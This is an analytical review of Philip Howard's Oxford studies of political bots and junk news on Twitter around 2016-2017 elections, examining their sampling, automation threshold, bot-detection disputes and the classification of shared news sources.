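# Philip N. Howard's studies of political bots and junk news in elections

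## The data memos and the Twitter samples behind them

Philip N. Howard is a social scientist who studies technology and politics. The Oxford Internet Institute's profile page, *Professor Philip Howard*, lists him as Professor of Internet Studies and director of Oxford University's Programme on Democracy and Technology. He was the institute's director of research from September 2016 and its director from 2018 to 2021. In 2016 and 2017 his research group, the Project on Computational Propaganda, published a series of short studies of Twitter (now X) around the Brexit referendum, the 2016 US presidential election and the 2017 votes in France, Britain and Germany. Several came out days before the polls opened. The studies measured how much political traffic came from accounts that posted fast enough to suggest automation, and how many of the links people shared led to unreliable sources presented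 as news.

### The project and its publications

The work began at the University of Washington with a small grant from the US National Science Foundation, listed in Grantome, a database of public research awards, at $218,825 for September 2014 to August 2016. Howard's team was then thinking mainly of international crises, not Western elections. The grant's description, which the research network CPS-VO hosts under the title *EAGER*, describes political bots as appearing mostly in such crises, usually to help "a government in trouble". The European Research Council gave far more, €1,980,112 for 2015 to 2020, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *Computational Propaganda* (2018). In both descriptions, the researchers promise "real-time" social science for journalists and policy experts, which partly explains why the results appeared as they did.

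Bence Kollanyi, then a doctoral student in sociology at Corvinus University of Budapest, co-wrote all the studies discussed here. Samuel Woolley of the University of Washington worked on the US memos of autumn 2016. Samantha Bradshaw, Lisa-Maria Neudert and Gillian Bolsover, all at Oxford, were co-authors in 2017, when the project began to classify links.

The project used the term "computational propaganda" for the spread of misleading political content with the help of automation and platform algorithms. A political bot is a social media account that posts on political topics and is run wholly or partly by software. *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit* (Howard and Kollanyi, 2016) gives two simple examples, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, which were the busiest accounts on each side of the referendum debate. Both wrote nothing new and mechanically retweeted messages from their own camp. Because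 outsiders cannot see the software behind an account, the project instead counted highly automated accounts, which it defined as those averaging at least 50 posts a day on the tracked hashtags.

Junk news was the project's category for extreme, hyper-partisan, conspiratorial or false political content presented as news. The common term at the time was "fake news", which Howard, Bolsover and colleagues (2017) called "difficult to operationalize" in *Junk News and Bots during the U.S. Election*, meaning hard to turn into a rule that coders can apply. They did not explain why, but their description of fake news websites shows the difficulty. Such sites deliberately publish misleading or incorrect information for political, economic or cultural gain, so a coder would have to check the facts of each story and establish the publisher's motive. The project instead sorted links by the kind of organization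 that had produced the content.

Most of the studies were data memos of about five pages. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016) describes data memos as "quick snapshots of analysis on current events" that reflect considered analysis but "have not been peer-reviewed". The project's working papers were longer and had gone through what it called collegial review. Only its articles, book chapters and books had passed formal peer review. The Brexit study was labelled a "research note" and presented as preliminary.

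That note came out in June 2016, before the referendum. Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley then wrote four memos on the US campaign. *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the First U.S. Presidential Debate* (2016), which the project posted on 18 October, uses tweets from late September. Companion memos covered the *Second U.S. Presidential Debate* (2016) and the *Third U.S. Presidential Debate* (2016), the latter posted on 27 October. The memo on the election itself is dated 17 November, nine days after the vote.

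In the first memo of 2017, published on 26 March, Howard, Bolsover and colleagues returned to the American data and reported on the links that Twitter users in Michigan, a closely fought state, had shared the previous November. A day later, Neudert, Kollanyi and Howard (2017) published *Junk News and Bots during the German Federal Presidency Election*, on a February contest in which an assembly, not the electorate, chose the president. Two memos covered France, both under the main title *Junk News and Bots during the French Presidential Election*. Howard, Bradshaw and colleagues (2017) published the first on 22 April, the eve of the first round, and Desigaud, Howard and colleagues (2017) published the other on 4 May, before the second round. Two more memos covered Britain: *Junk News and Bots during the 2017 UK General Election*, which Gallacher, Kaminska and colleagues (2017) published on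 31 May, and *Social Media and News Sources During the 2017 UK General Election*, which Kaminska, Gallacher and colleagues (2017) published on 5 June.

*Junk News and Bots during the German Parliamentary Election* (Neudert, Kollanyi and Howard, 2017), published in September, covered the German federal vote. *Social Media, News and Political Information during the US Election* (Howard, Kollanyi and colleagues, 2017), published nine days later, extended the Michigan analysis to the whole United States and compared swing states with the rest. The year's last memo, *Russian Involvement and Junk News during Brexit* (Narayanan, Howard and colleagues, 2017), was published on 19 December and reported a search of the project's referendum archive for Russian accounts and sources.

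### Choosing hashtags and recording the stream

These studies all collected tweets in the same way, starting with a list of hashtags, the words marked with # that users add to link a tweet to a topic. For the referendum, Howard and Kollanyi downloaded two small pilot data sets, extracted the hashtags each side used most, and added some neutral ones, which gave them ten for Leave, ten for Remain and five neutral tags such as #euref. In the United States, the team picked hashtags it saw in active use and added a few in the final week. For France, Howard, Bradshaw and colleagues consulted country experts as well as pilot data. They warned that hashtags are more varied in multi-party systems, so their list might miss smaller conversations.

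A program then recorded matching tweets from Twitter's free public data feed, the Streaming API. It had to run live because Twitter's other free source, the Search API, reached back only seven days, as the Twitter sampling study *Variation across Scales* (2020) notes. The project could also reuse the recordings to answer new questions. For example, the swing-state memo draws on 22,117,221 tweets from 1 to 11 November 2016, and the memo on Russia and Brexit draws on 5.8 million from two weeks of June that year.

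The feed returned a tweet if it matched in any of four ways:

- the hashtag stood in the tweet's own text;
- the tweet linked to a page whose address or title contained it;
- the tweet was a retweet of a message that contained it;
- the tweet quoted another tweet that contained it, with only a link pointing to the original.

The last route brought in tweets with no visible hashtag. One example in the Brexit note is a jibe telling David Cameron to pack his things; the tags #voteleave and #takecontrol appear only in the tweet it quotes. Howard and Kollanyi collected such tweets but left them out of their hashtag counts, which cover only tweets with a tracked hashtag in the text. They counted a repeated hashtag once per tweet, and if a tweet had several different hashtags, they counted it in every category those hashtags belonged to. As a result, their table of hashtag use adds up to 1,831,626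 while their table of tweets adds up to 1,278,410, and percentages from the two are not interchangeable.

### From hashtags to camps

The researchers had to assign each hashtag to a camp to compare the two sides. They put tweets with only Leave hashtags in one group, tweets with only Remain hashtags in another, and tweets that combined hashtags from different camps in mixed groups. Kollanyi and colleagues did the same for the US election with 20 hashtags for Trump, 20 for Clinton and seven neutral ones.

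The lists are even in length, but some of the assignments are doubtful. #MAGA and #ImWithHer are declarations of support, but the memo also counts #Trump as pro-Trump and #Clinton as pro-Clinton, though these are just names. An insult tagged #Trump, with no other tracked hashtag, would therefore have counted as support for Trump. The memo excludes mentions of the candidates' user names for a similar reason, that these "reveal little about the political affinity of the user". It is hard to see why a surname used as a hashtag should reveal much more.

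The referendum data has the same ambiguity, because #brexit was both the most common Leave hashtag and the ordinary name of the subject. Howard and Kollanyi quote a tweet that advises undecided voters to see how Rupert Murdoch is voting and do the opposite: "Vote to stay in the Union #brexit". They treat it as an exception and maintain that most uses still accompanied messages for leaving. Their finding that Leave hashtags dominated does not depend on this. The unambiguous #voteleave appeared 341,839 times, about three times as often as #StrongerIn and nearly as often as all ten Remain hashtags together (363,217). But the ambiguity of #brexit does cast doubt on the size of Leave's lead, 54 per cent of hashtag uses against 20.

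The European memos of 2017 were more careful. In their memo on the German presidency, Neudert and colleagues grouped tweets by the candidate and parties they concerned, and warned that using a hashtag is weak evidence of a user's loyalties. The first French memo likewise describes traffic as being about Macron or Le Pen, and notes that the researchers could not tell whether highly automated accounts were promoting a candidate or attacking one.

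### People outside the sample

These samples omit people who discussed an election without using a tracked hashtag and include people who used one while talking about something else. The project repeatedly acknowledged both problems. It was less careful with the word "voters", which appears in the titles of several memos, because the method did not establish that a Twitter user could vote or did.

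The samples also had weak location data. In November 2016 Kollanyi and colleagues wrote that too few users geotagged their profiles to map the traffic within the United States. The Michigan and swing-state memos instead used the free-text location field in user profiles, where people can type anything, including misspellings and jokes. Howard and colleagues could place 7,083,691 of their 22 million tweets (32 per cent) in a state this way. They used the stated location as a proxy for the user's constituency, but conceded that researchers outside Twitter know little about who fills in the field.

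Michigan also provides the clearest evidence that hashtags don't measure votes. Tweets with only pro-Trump hashtags made up 56.7 per cent of the state's sample and those with only pro-Clinton hashtags 20.3 per cent, while polls there showed the candidates roughly level until election day. Howard, Bolsover and colleagues point out this mismatch. Hashtag volume reflects who tweets a lot and who uses hashtags consistently, and the Brexit note had already cautioned against inferring voter intent from it.

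### The one per cent cap

Twitter stated that the Streaming API returned at most one per cent of all public tweets at any given time. The limit was a share of everything being posted on Twitter, not of the tweets about an election, so the feed could deliver every matching tweet as long as the matches stayed below that limit. Above it, Twitter withheld some matching tweets by a method it did not disclose.

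So the cap mattered for some votes much more than for others. Dividing the memos' totals by the length of each collection period, in whole days, gives a rough idea of the load:

| Event | Days collected | Tweets | Average per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brexit referendum | 5–12 June 2016 | over 1.5 million | about 8,000 | Howard and Kollanyi |
| First US debate | 26–29 September 2016 | 9.0 million | about 94,000 | Kollanyi and colleagues |
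| Second US debate | 9–12 October 2016 | 11.5 million | about 120,000 | Kollanyi and colleagues |
| Third US debate | 19–22 October 2016 | 10.0 million | about 104,000 | Kollanyi and colleagues |
| US election | 1–9 November 2016 | 19.4 million | about 90,000 | Kollanyi and colleagues |
| German presidency | 11–13 February 2017 | 121,582 | about 1,700 | Neudert and colleagues |
| French first round | 13–19 March 2017 | 842,146 | about 5,000 | Howard, Bradshaw and colleagues |

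Kollanyi and colleagues report that on US Election Day their server was recording 170,000 tweets an hour and hit the cap. The figure is plausible, since Twitter users were posting some 400 million tweets a day in early 2013, and one per cent of that is about 167,000 an hour. The German and French samples ran so far below this level that they were probably close to complete for their hashtags. The debate samples averaged around 100,000 tweets an hour, quiet nights included, so the feed may well have hit the cap during the broadcasts too, although Kollanyi and colleagues mention it only for Election Day.

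The memos cite *Is the Sample Good Enough?* (Morstatter, Pfeffer and colleagues, 2013) for the one per cent limit on Twitter's free Streaming API, but the paper is mainly about how that limit affects research. It compares tweets about Syria collected over four weeks from December 2011 through the Streaming API and through the Firehose, Twitter's expensive feed of every public tweet, using identical search terms. The Streaming API delivered 528,592 tweets and the Firehose 1,280,344. The Streaming API's average daily coverage was 43.5 per cent, and it fell when the volume of matching tweets spiked.

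The missing tweets were not a random selection. Morstatter and colleagues ranked hashtags by frequency in the free feed and the Firehose and compared the rankings. Long lists agreed well, but the free feed was often misleading about the top few hashtags, and on some days its ranking ran opposite to the true one. Random samples of the same size, drawn from the Firehose, did much better. One day of the free feed also identified only 50 to 60 per cent of the 100 most central users in the retweet network. However, the feed covered users about as well as it covered tweets, which they took as a good sign that it did not favour particular kinds of user, such as very active ones. This is somewhat reassuring for a project that studies such accounts. The Syrian data do not directly test the election samples, though, and Morstatter and colleagues listed elections among the subjects still to be checked.

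Researchers had ways to gauge the problem. *When is it Biased?* (2014) used a separate Twitter feed, a smaller but random sample of all tweets, to find when the Streaming API was skewed. Twitter also sent rate-limit messages when it withheld tweets, and *Variation across Scales* used these to estimate how many were missing. Kollanyi and colleagues give no such estimate for Election Day. Their first debate memo found that the surge in traffic around the broadcast came mostly from real users with neutral hashtags. If Election Day was similar, the tweets lost at the cap came disproportionately from ordinary users, and the recorded shares for the two camps and for highly automated accounts would be somewhat too high in the busiest hours.

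## Inferring automation from posting rates

The project classed an account as highly automated if it averaged at least 50 posts a day, which meant 350 tweets in the week of Brexit data and 450 in the nine days around the US election. This average would include someone who posted 450 times on election night and then went silent, but not an account that posted 49 times every day.

Howard and Kollanyi acknowledged that very keen human users could reach 50 posts a day, especially if they mostly retweeted, and that the rule could miss bots that lay dormant and tweeted only occasionally. The category was also wider than the word "bot" suggests, because it included people who used scheduling software to help run their own accounts. The researchers still thought the threshold generally picked out accounts with "some level of automation". They gave no reason for choosing 50 over 30 or 100, and they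 reported no test of the rule on accounts already known to be human or automated. Some later memos dropped the distinction between these accounts and bots. Desigaud and colleagues, for instance, define the accounts by posting rate and then write of traffic "generated by the bots we are able to track".

The team also searched for bots that identified themselves, mainly by looking for "bot" in account names and descriptions. In the referendum sample, these accounts posted 1,531 of 1,278,410 tweets, or 0.1 per cent. (The printed total is 0.8 per cent, which is the sum of the percentages in the rows above it.) Howard and Kollanyi expected the real number of bots to be higher, because many would not disclose themselves. They also mention checking which platform users posted from, which is more direct evidence of automation than posting speed, but they give no separate figures for it.

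### The referendum

Highly automated accounts posted 14.0 per cent of the referendum tweets that Howard and Kollanyi sorted by camp. The share was 14.7 per cent for tweets with only Leave hashtags, 15.1 per cent for those with only Remain hashtags, 5.7 per cent for neutral tweets, and 33.3 per cent for the small group that mixed Leave, Remain and neutral hashtags. One of the note's headline findings, that different perspectives used different levels of automation, is therefore true of the neutral and mixed tweets but not of the two campaigns. Leave had about three and a half times as many highly automated tweets as Remain (97,431 against 28,075), but it also had about three and a half times as many tweets altogether.

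Another headline finding was that less than one per cent of accounts generated almost a third of all the messages. The abstract presents this as part of the evidence that political bots had "a small but strategic role". However, these accounts were those that posted at least 100 times in the week, or about 14 times a day, which is far below the threshold for high automation. There were fewer than 2,000 of them among more than 300,000 users, and Howard and Kollanyi write that not even the majority were bots. The figure shows that a few users post a large share of the messages on Twitter, but Gallacher and colleagues repeated it a year later, again right after a sentence about political bots.

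The evidence is better for the ten busiest accounts, because the researchers looked at them individually. They judged seven almost certain to be bots and two more to be bots with a little human curation. The UK Independence Party (UKIP) curated the remaining account, probably with some automation.

### Five to one in the United States

For the US election, Kollanyi and colleagues found that 4,160 accounts in the highly automated category, about one in 890 users in the sample, posted 17.9 per cent of 18.9 million tweets. The top 20 averaged more than 1,300 tweets a day, or almost one a minute around the clock, which is hard to explain without software. But the 100 busiest accounts posted only about 450,000 of the category's roughly 3.4 million tweets. The other 4,060 averaged about 80 a day, which a person could manage by retweeting for an evening.

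The memo's best-known figure is that highly automated accounts posted five pro-Trump tweets for every pro-Clinton one. Two separate differences produce this ratio:

- There were 10,426,547 tweets with only Trump hashtags and 3,618,778 with only Clinton hashtags, a ratio of 2.9 to 1.
- Highly automated accounts posted 22.9 per cent of the Trump tweets and 13.6 per cent of the Clinton tweets, a ratio of 1.7 to 1.

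Multiplied together, these give 4.9 to 1. If both camps had been equally automated, the ratio would still have been almost three to one, because Trump hashtags were so much more common. They were more common among ordinary accounts too, by about 2.6 to 1. The camps did differ in automation by the memo's measure, whereas the two sides in the referendum data were nearly equal, but the difference is much smaller than "5:1" suggests.

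Kollanyi and colleagues also reported that the gap had widened from 4:1 at the first debate to 5:1 by election day. The ratios were 4.4, 4.2, 6.9 and 4.9 for the three debates and the election, so the widening depends on comparing only the first and last values. The team also tracked a different number of hashtags each time (52, 66, 72 and 47), and warned that the samples differed in length and in the days of the week they covered.

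The share of all traffic from highly automated accounts rose across the debates, from 23.3 to 26.1 to 27.2 per cent, then fell to 17.9 per cent for the election. That fall is hard to reconcile with the memo's statement that bot activity "reached an all-time high". The authors explain the fall by saying that the sample period was longer and that many highly automated accounts "were disabled after Election Day". The first explanation is plausible, because more people can keep up 50 posts a day for a few days around a debate than for nine days in a row.

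There is little evidence for the second claim. The sample ends on 9 November, one day after the vote. Posting by the highly automated accounts did fall that day, but campaign hashtags such as #votetrump had just lost their purpose, so humans would have stopped using them too. Kollanyi and colleagues do not report checking whether any account had closed or stayed silent. Even complete silence from these accounts on 9 November would have lowered their nine-day share only from about 20 per cent to 18, assuming an average day's traffic.

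The memo also claims that pro-Trump programmers "strategically colonized pro-Clinton hashtags". Its evidence is that 81.9 per cent of highly automated tweets contained some Trump hashtag, up from about 67 per cent at the debates. Most of these used Trump hashtags alone, and only about 9 per cent of highly automated tweets combined Trump and Clinton hashtags. A Clinton supporter who wrote #Trump and #NeverTrump in the same tweet would have been counted in that mixed group, so the count cannot show which side was using the other's hashtags. The text puts automation at one third among tweets that mixed Trump, Clinton and neutral hashtags, but the table gives 13.3 per cent. One third was the Brexit figure, and the sentence is nearly identical to one in the Brexit note, so it was probably carried over by mistake.

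### France, Britain and Germany

In Europe the project applied the same daily rate to collection periods of three to ten days:

| Vote | Days collected | Tweets needed to pass | Share from highly automated accounts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German presidency, February 2017 | 3 | 150 | 5.7% | Neudert and colleagues |
| French first round, March 2017 | 7 | 350 | 7.2% | First French memo |
| French second round, April 2017 | 3 | 150 | 16.4% | Desigaud and colleagues |
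| British general election, May 2017 | 7 | 350 | 12.3% | Gallacher and colleagues |
| German parliament, September 2017 | 10 | 500 | 7.4% | Neudert and colleagues |

The second British memo, by Kaminska and colleagues, put the share at 16.5 per cent shortly before the vote.

Desigaud and colleagues reported in their abstract that the French proportion had doubled between the rounds. In the body of the memo they warn that they had changed the hashtags, and that daily traffic in the new sample was more than two and a half times as high. They do not mention that the window had shrunk from seven days to three, so an account now needed 150 tweets to qualify instead of 350. The three days included a television appearance by Macron, when automated and ordinary traffic peaked together. The German presidential sample also covered a short window without producing a high figure, but that contest drew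 about 40,000 tweets a day, against 320,000 in France. More people will pass a fixed threshold when there is more to tweet about, whether or not they use software.

The French memos also count the highly automated accounts tweeting about each candidate. In the second round, the counts were 588 for Macron, 587 for Le Pen and 587 for general election hashtags. The obvious explanation for such similar numbers is that the three rows list nearly the same accounts, a single group of fewer than 600 very active users who tweeted about everybody. The accounts in the Le Pen row averaged only 74 tweets each on her hashtags, half of what they needed to pass the threshold, so they must have qualified on their total across all the hashtags. Desigaud and colleagues instead took the counts to mean that over 500 accounts were "doing this work for each candidate".

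The same seems to have happened in the first round, where each of five candidates had between 93 and 106 such accounts. It also seems to have happened at least partly in Britain, where Gallacher and colleagues wrote that highly automated accounts "associated with the Labour Party" were the most productive. Those 179 accounts averaged 121 tweets on Labour hashtags, against a threshold of 350. They produced 11.7 per cent of Labour traffic, close to the Conservative figure of 11.1 per cent and below the Scottish National Party's 15.6 per cent.

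In Germany, Neudert and colleagues found 92 highly automated accounts in September 2017, which posted 73,012 tweets in ten days, or about 79 a day each. The memo's abstract describes most of the bots as "working in the service of the far-right AfD" (Alternative für Deutschland). That claim rests on a table in which highly automated accounts produced 15.0 per cent of tweets with AfD hashtags, compared with 7.3 per cent for Angela Merkel's Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies, 7.6 per cent for the Social Democrats and 12.3 per cent for the Left party. About three fifths of highly automated tweets carried an AfD hashtag.

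One of those hashtags was #afd, which the party's opponents also used. In the French and British memos, the researchers concede that they "cannot know who manages these accounts" and that, without analysing the tweets' content, they could not tell promotion from attack. The German method was the same. Most of these accounts may well have supported the AfD. With only 92 accounts, the researchers could have read the tweets to find out, but they don't report doing so.

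### The dispute over counting bots

Simple posting-rate rules, including Howard and Kollanyi's, have been "contentious in the research community", according to a review from the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation. Early reactions were friendlier. In autumn 2016, Shawn Musgrave, a writer for the Electome, an election project at the MIT Media Lab, discussed the first debate memo in the technology magazine Motherboard. The memo had attributed about a third of pro-Trump traffic and a fifth of pro-Clinton traffic to highly automated accounts. Musgrave left open whether these estimates were accurate but credited the authors with raising public awareness of election bots.

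The Electome team had instead found suspicious accounts by their repeated text. About a dozen accounts kept posting the same sentence about immigration policy, with the same odd capitalisation and a link to the same video. Such repetition across accounts is better evidence of automation, or at least of coordination, than a high posting rate.

The data journalist Michael Kreil attacked the rule most directly. In notes to a conference talk, Kreil (2019) called it "a pure assertion" and applied it to 306,954 accounts whose owners' identity Twitter had verified. Over nine days in November 2018, 1.46 per cent of them posted 450 tweets or more, and these accounts produced 30.7 per cent of the group's tweets. Both figures are higher than those for the US election. Kreil considered this result absurd, since verified users should include fewer bots than the general public.

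But Kreil counted all tweets, whereas the memo counted only those in a sample collected through election hashtags, and it is much harder to reach 50 a day on one subject. Verified accounts also included companies and media outlets, which have staff to post for them. The test shows that 50 posts a day is a poor sign of automation on its own (the author Cory Doctorow, one of Kreil's examples, averaged 142), but it does not give an error rate for the Oxford rule.

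Emilio Ferrara's group at the University of Southern California also estimated bot activity in the same US election, using Botometer, a machine-learning tool that scores accounts on more than 1,000 features, including their timing, language and networks. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) report in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research* that the group attributed 19 per cent of the tweets to bots, close to the 17.9 per cent that Kollanyi and colleagues found at Oxford. But Kreil points out that Ferrara's group classed 14.4 per cent of accounts as automated, more than a hundred times the Oxford share of 0.11 per cent. It had scored only the 50,000 busiest accounts and extrapolated to the rest. Because the two teams counted such different sets of accounts as bots, their agreement on tweets does not confirm either method.

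Botometer also makes serious errors. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser ran it daily for three months on 4,134 accounts, including American and German politicians and openly labelled bots. Assuming that 15 per cent of Twitter accounts were bots, and using a strict cut-off from an earlier German study, they found that 41 per cent of the accounts it flagged were human and that it missed about 80 per cent of the bots. In a test that combined German politicians with bots, 76 per cent of the flagged accounts were human.

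These error rates are for Botometer and don't directly measure the accuracy of the 50-posts rule, but the same reasoning applies. When bots are rare, even a small error rate among humans can result in far more humans than bots being flagged. The Oxford rule flagged one account in 890, so if one user in 890 was obsessed enough with the election to post at that pace, every flagged account could have been human.

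Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected flagged accounts by hand. Of 121 supposed bots from a study of vaccine tweets, 116 were people or organisations with no sign of automation, and the other five were harmless. None of 109 supposed bots among the followers of German parties was a bot in any meaningful sense. Gallwitz and Kreil also argued that the usual procedure is circular, because researchers who choose the cut-off score in effect choose how many bots they will find.

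That criticism fits the 50-posts rule well. In the referendum data, lowering the threshold from 350 tweets a week to 100 raises the share of traffic from accounts above it from 14 per cent to 32. Their other findings are harder to apply to the rule. Botometer often flagged accounts that had tweeted once or had been inactive for years, which a rule based on high activity would not flag. They also defined a "social bot" as an automated account that poses as a human to manipulate opinion, and had yet to see a credible example. In the Brexit note, an account that simply retweets automatically, such as @ivoteLeave, could count as a bot without meeting that definition.

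In *Bot or not* (2020), Twitter objected that someone who tweets 100 times a day about the Super Bowl may just love football, and that friends who tweet together about the environment are citizens running a campaign. It added that outside research on bots was rarely peer-reviewed, which was true of the data memos. Twitter had more information about its accounts than any outsider, but also a commercial interest in there being few bots, and the post contains no figures that would settle the dispute.

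In *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2023), Cresci, Yang and colleagues, some of whom helped make Botometer, accused Gallwitz and Kreil of condemning a whole field on the evidence of one tool. They also objected to how the two had labelled accounts. Many detectors treat any partly automated account as a bot, so a critic who labels such accounts human will find false positives by definition. This objection is fair for accounts that cross-post from other apps, but it does not explain the many flagged accounts that showed no automation.

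Cresci and colleagues concede that detectors trained on known bots often fail on new ones. They recommend that researchers always check a sample of results by hand, with several people labelling accounts independently under published criteria, and that they score degrees of automation instead of classifying each account as bot or human. The Oxford memos describe none of this beyond a look at the busiest accounts.

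Howard's project later published a method for detecting whether a small group is inflating a hashtag, without trying to separate bots from hyperactive humans. *Measuring Traffic Manipulation on Twitter* (Nimmo, 2019) combines the average number of posts per user, the proportion of retweets and the share of traffic from the 50 most active accounts into a single score. Nimmo also noted that bots in large networks generally post less often than bots working alone, because their impact comes from the number of accounts. A network of 10,000 accounts that each tweeted ten times a day would produce 100,000 tweets daily, and no account would come near the 50-post threshold.

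## Classifying shared links as junk news

The 2016 memos counted tweets and accounts. From March 2017, the project also checked where the links in tweets led, to find out what people were sharing as political news. It measured this separately from automation, so a link to a junk news site counted the same whether a person or a program had posted it.

### From a link to a category

The researchers extracted the tweets that contained links, identified and categorised the website behind each link, and counted the website's shares. *Sourcing and Automation of Political News and Information over Social Media* (Bradshaw, Howard and colleagues, 2019), a peer-reviewed article on the United States, describes these steps most fully. The researchers expanded shortened addresses, cut each address down to its domain or subdomain, and labelled 710 of these by hand. A script then copied the labels to the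 individual links. Each share is counted, so an article that 500 people tweeted counts 500 times.

For the Michigan memo, *Junk News and Bots during the U.S. Election*, the coders drafted their categories using about 3,500 links, revised them and then recoded everything. In France and Britain they coded a random tenth of the links. The main categories were professional news, professional political content (from parties, governments and experts) and other political content, which included junk news along with blogs, satire, religious sites, WikiLeaks and Russian state outlets. The remaining links went to social media platforms, non-political pages and pages the coders could not open or read. The project excluded these links when it compared countries, and called the links in the main categories "relevant content".

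The 2017 definition limits junk news to material from organizations that "do not employ professional journalists" and present commentary as news. It lists stylistic features such as excessive capitals, personal attacks and emotionally charged pictures. It adds that "much of" this content is deliberately false, so falsehood is typical but not required. Kaminska and colleagues dropped "much of" in their British memo, which made all junk news deliberately false by definition. But their coders still judged websites, not stories.

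A true story from a listed site therefore counts as junk news, and a false story in a newspaper counts as professional news. The first case was probably common, because Bradshaw and colleagues often saw junk news sites mix in factual reports and news agency copy to look legitimate. Judging sources is more practical because a team can examine 710 websites but not the 3.26 million links in the article's election sample. But the results do not measure how much false information people shared.

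### Five criteria and a disputed list

Narayanan, Kollanyi and colleagues (2018), in *Polarization, Partisanship and Junk News Consumption over Social Media in the US*, replaced the definition with a checklist. A source was junk news if it met at least three of these five criteria:

- **Professionalism:** it hides who writes, edits or owns it, and does not correct errors.
- **Style:** it uses emotive language, personal attacks, misleading headlines or excessive capitals.
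- **Credibility:** it relies on false information or conspiracy theories and does not check facts.
- **Bias:** its reporting is highly slanted, and it often runs opinion as news.
- **Counterfeit:** it imitates the look of professional news.

A source could count as junk news without meeting the credibility criterion if it was slanted, shrill and published no corrections. To judge a site's style, Bradshaw and colleagues' coders read at least five front-page stories and counted its style against it if three used propaganda techniques. For bias and credibility, they also consulted fact-checkers and rating sites. Breitbart and the Daily Caller were on the junk news list. The Huffington Post and Fox News showed some bias but were left off because they generally met the other standards.

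Narayanan and colleagues sorted 13,477 well-connected Twitter accounts into ten groups and checked them for links to a list of 91 sources. One group of 1,936 Trump supporters posted 55 per cent of all links to the listed sources. Several news outlets reported this as a finding about "fake news", and critics then attacked the list.

The American Conservative's *Oxford’s Junk Science on Fake News* counted 78 right-leaning sites among the 91 and only three on the left, though the second number is probably a little low because it omits the liberal site Crooks and Liars. Fox News' *Oxford study saying Trump supporters share more fake news is fake news* and Daily Caller News Foundation's *The University Of Oxford Thinks The Daily Caller And Other Mainstream Sites* objected to including the Daily Caller and National Review. Outside the right, Nieman Lab's *The far right sharing fake news or conservatives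 sharing conservative journalism* (2018) also questioned why National Review, the New York Daily News and the pollster Rasmussen Reports were in the same category as stories about a Clinton sex network. It quotes Erik Wemple of the Washington Post, who thought it sensible to judge sources but suspected that the study had "merely caught conservatives sharing conservative journalism".

Howard told Wemple he thought National Review had "lost points on commentary masking as news", which is at most part of the checklist. He said Mediaite, a site about the media, was "probably scooped up" because the far right used links to its stories as news items. Being shared by the far right is not one of the five criteria. Using it to classify sites as junk also makes it circular to conclude that the far right shares junk. Howard told another reporter that "anybody in their right mind" would call the listed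 sites extremist, sensationalist or conspiratorial.

These objections weaken the comparison between left and right more than they weaken the idea of junk news. The American Conservative names left-wing sites that it thinks belonged on the list, such as Daily Kos and Alternet, but does not estimate how often people shared them. Readers cannot remove the disputed sites, add the missing ones and recount, because the tables in the 2018 memo give totals for groups of users and not for sites. The dispute also affects the earlier American results, since Narayanan and colleagues drew their list from the same 22 million election tweets. The Michigan memo names none of its junk news sources, so readers cannot tell how many of its links went to magazines like National Review.

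The project measured agreement among its coders with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The minimum is 0.8, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *FAQs*. Narayanan and colleagues report 0.805, but only for the three "executive coders" who had devised the categories, not for the whole team of 12. Bradshaw and colleagues report 0.89. There is no alpha in the 2017 memos. Coders had to pass a short test in Britain and, that September, in Germany, while a single coder classified the links from the second French round. A high alpha means that trained coders applied the rules in the same way, but the rules could still pick out the wrong sites. Coders who consult the same rating websites will also tend to agree anyway.

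Five days after the memo, the project linked to some of its critics and welcomed "constructive debate and criticism" in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Coverage* (2018). The argument resumed over a later list when the conservative media-watch site NewsBusters, in *BLACKLIST* (2020), accused the institute of smearing conservative outlets.

### Michigan

Of the 138,686 tweets from users who gave a Michigan location, 25,339 contained a link. The memo's table classifies 24,783 links, of which 6,408 went to professional news and 6,469 to junk news. The project later used this roughly one-to-one ratio as its American benchmark. The abstract makes the stronger claim that professional news was "consistently smaller" in amount than junk news, but the difference over 11 days was 61 links, or less than one per cent.

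The memo also classes 46.5 per cent of political content as untrustworthy, a category made up of junk news, WikiLeaks and Russian sources. In the table, these sources account for 7,866 links, or 41.1 per cent of the 19,119 relevant links and 31.7 per cent of all links. Adding the links to citizen groups and religious sites gives exactly 46.5 per cent, which may explain the mistake or be a coincidence.

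No account in the Michigan sample passed the project's threshold for high automation, and only 2 per cent of the platforms that users posted from were known sources of bots. The researchers suggested that bots were less likely than people to state a location. They still concluded that "this computational propaganda" had outperformed real news, though they had no evidence that automation had spread any of it.

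The local coverage made a much stronger claim. In *‘Fake News’ Political Tweets Targeted Michigan During Presidential Election* (2017), the Detroit radio station WDET told listeners that about half of what appeared in their Twitter feeds around election day was "likely false information". But more than four fifths of the tweets the researchers collected had no link, and fewer than 5 per cent linked to junk news. The researchers had also recorded what people posted, not what appeared in their feeds, and had not checked whether the stories were false.

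Bradshaw told the station that professional news was at its lowest on election day. The memo puts the low point a day earlier, on 7 November, and lists it as a main finding. In the later national figures, links to junk news, WikiLeaks and Russian sources did peak on 7 November, but the ratio of professional news links to these was 0.7 to 1, the same as on 1 November. On election day, the ratio was 1.8 to 1. Bradshaw and colleagues concluded that the daily figures had no clear pattern.

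### The swing-state index

In September 2017 Howard and colleagues extended the analysis to every state. They added junk news, WikiLeaks and Russian links together as "polarizing content" and compared each state's share of it with the state's share of all political links:

index = ln [(state's polarizing links ÷ all polarizing links) ÷ (state's political links ÷ all political links)]

For example, a state with 4 per cent of the country's political links and 5 per cent of its polarizing links has a ratio of 1.25 and a score of +0.22. A score of zero matches the national level. The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio, so twice the national level (+0.69) is as far from zero as half of it (−0.69).

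On a logarithmic scale, the 16 swing states averaged +0.05 and the others −0.02, which puts the swing states about 5 per cent above the national level. Polarizing content made up 32 per cent of political links nationally, so its share was roughly 33.5 per cent in a typical swing state and 31 per cent elsewhere. This gap is small compared with the differences among states, and 16 states picked at random would often differ from the rest by as much. The medians are somewhat further apart (+0.09 and −0.03), so there may be a real difference, but a modest one.

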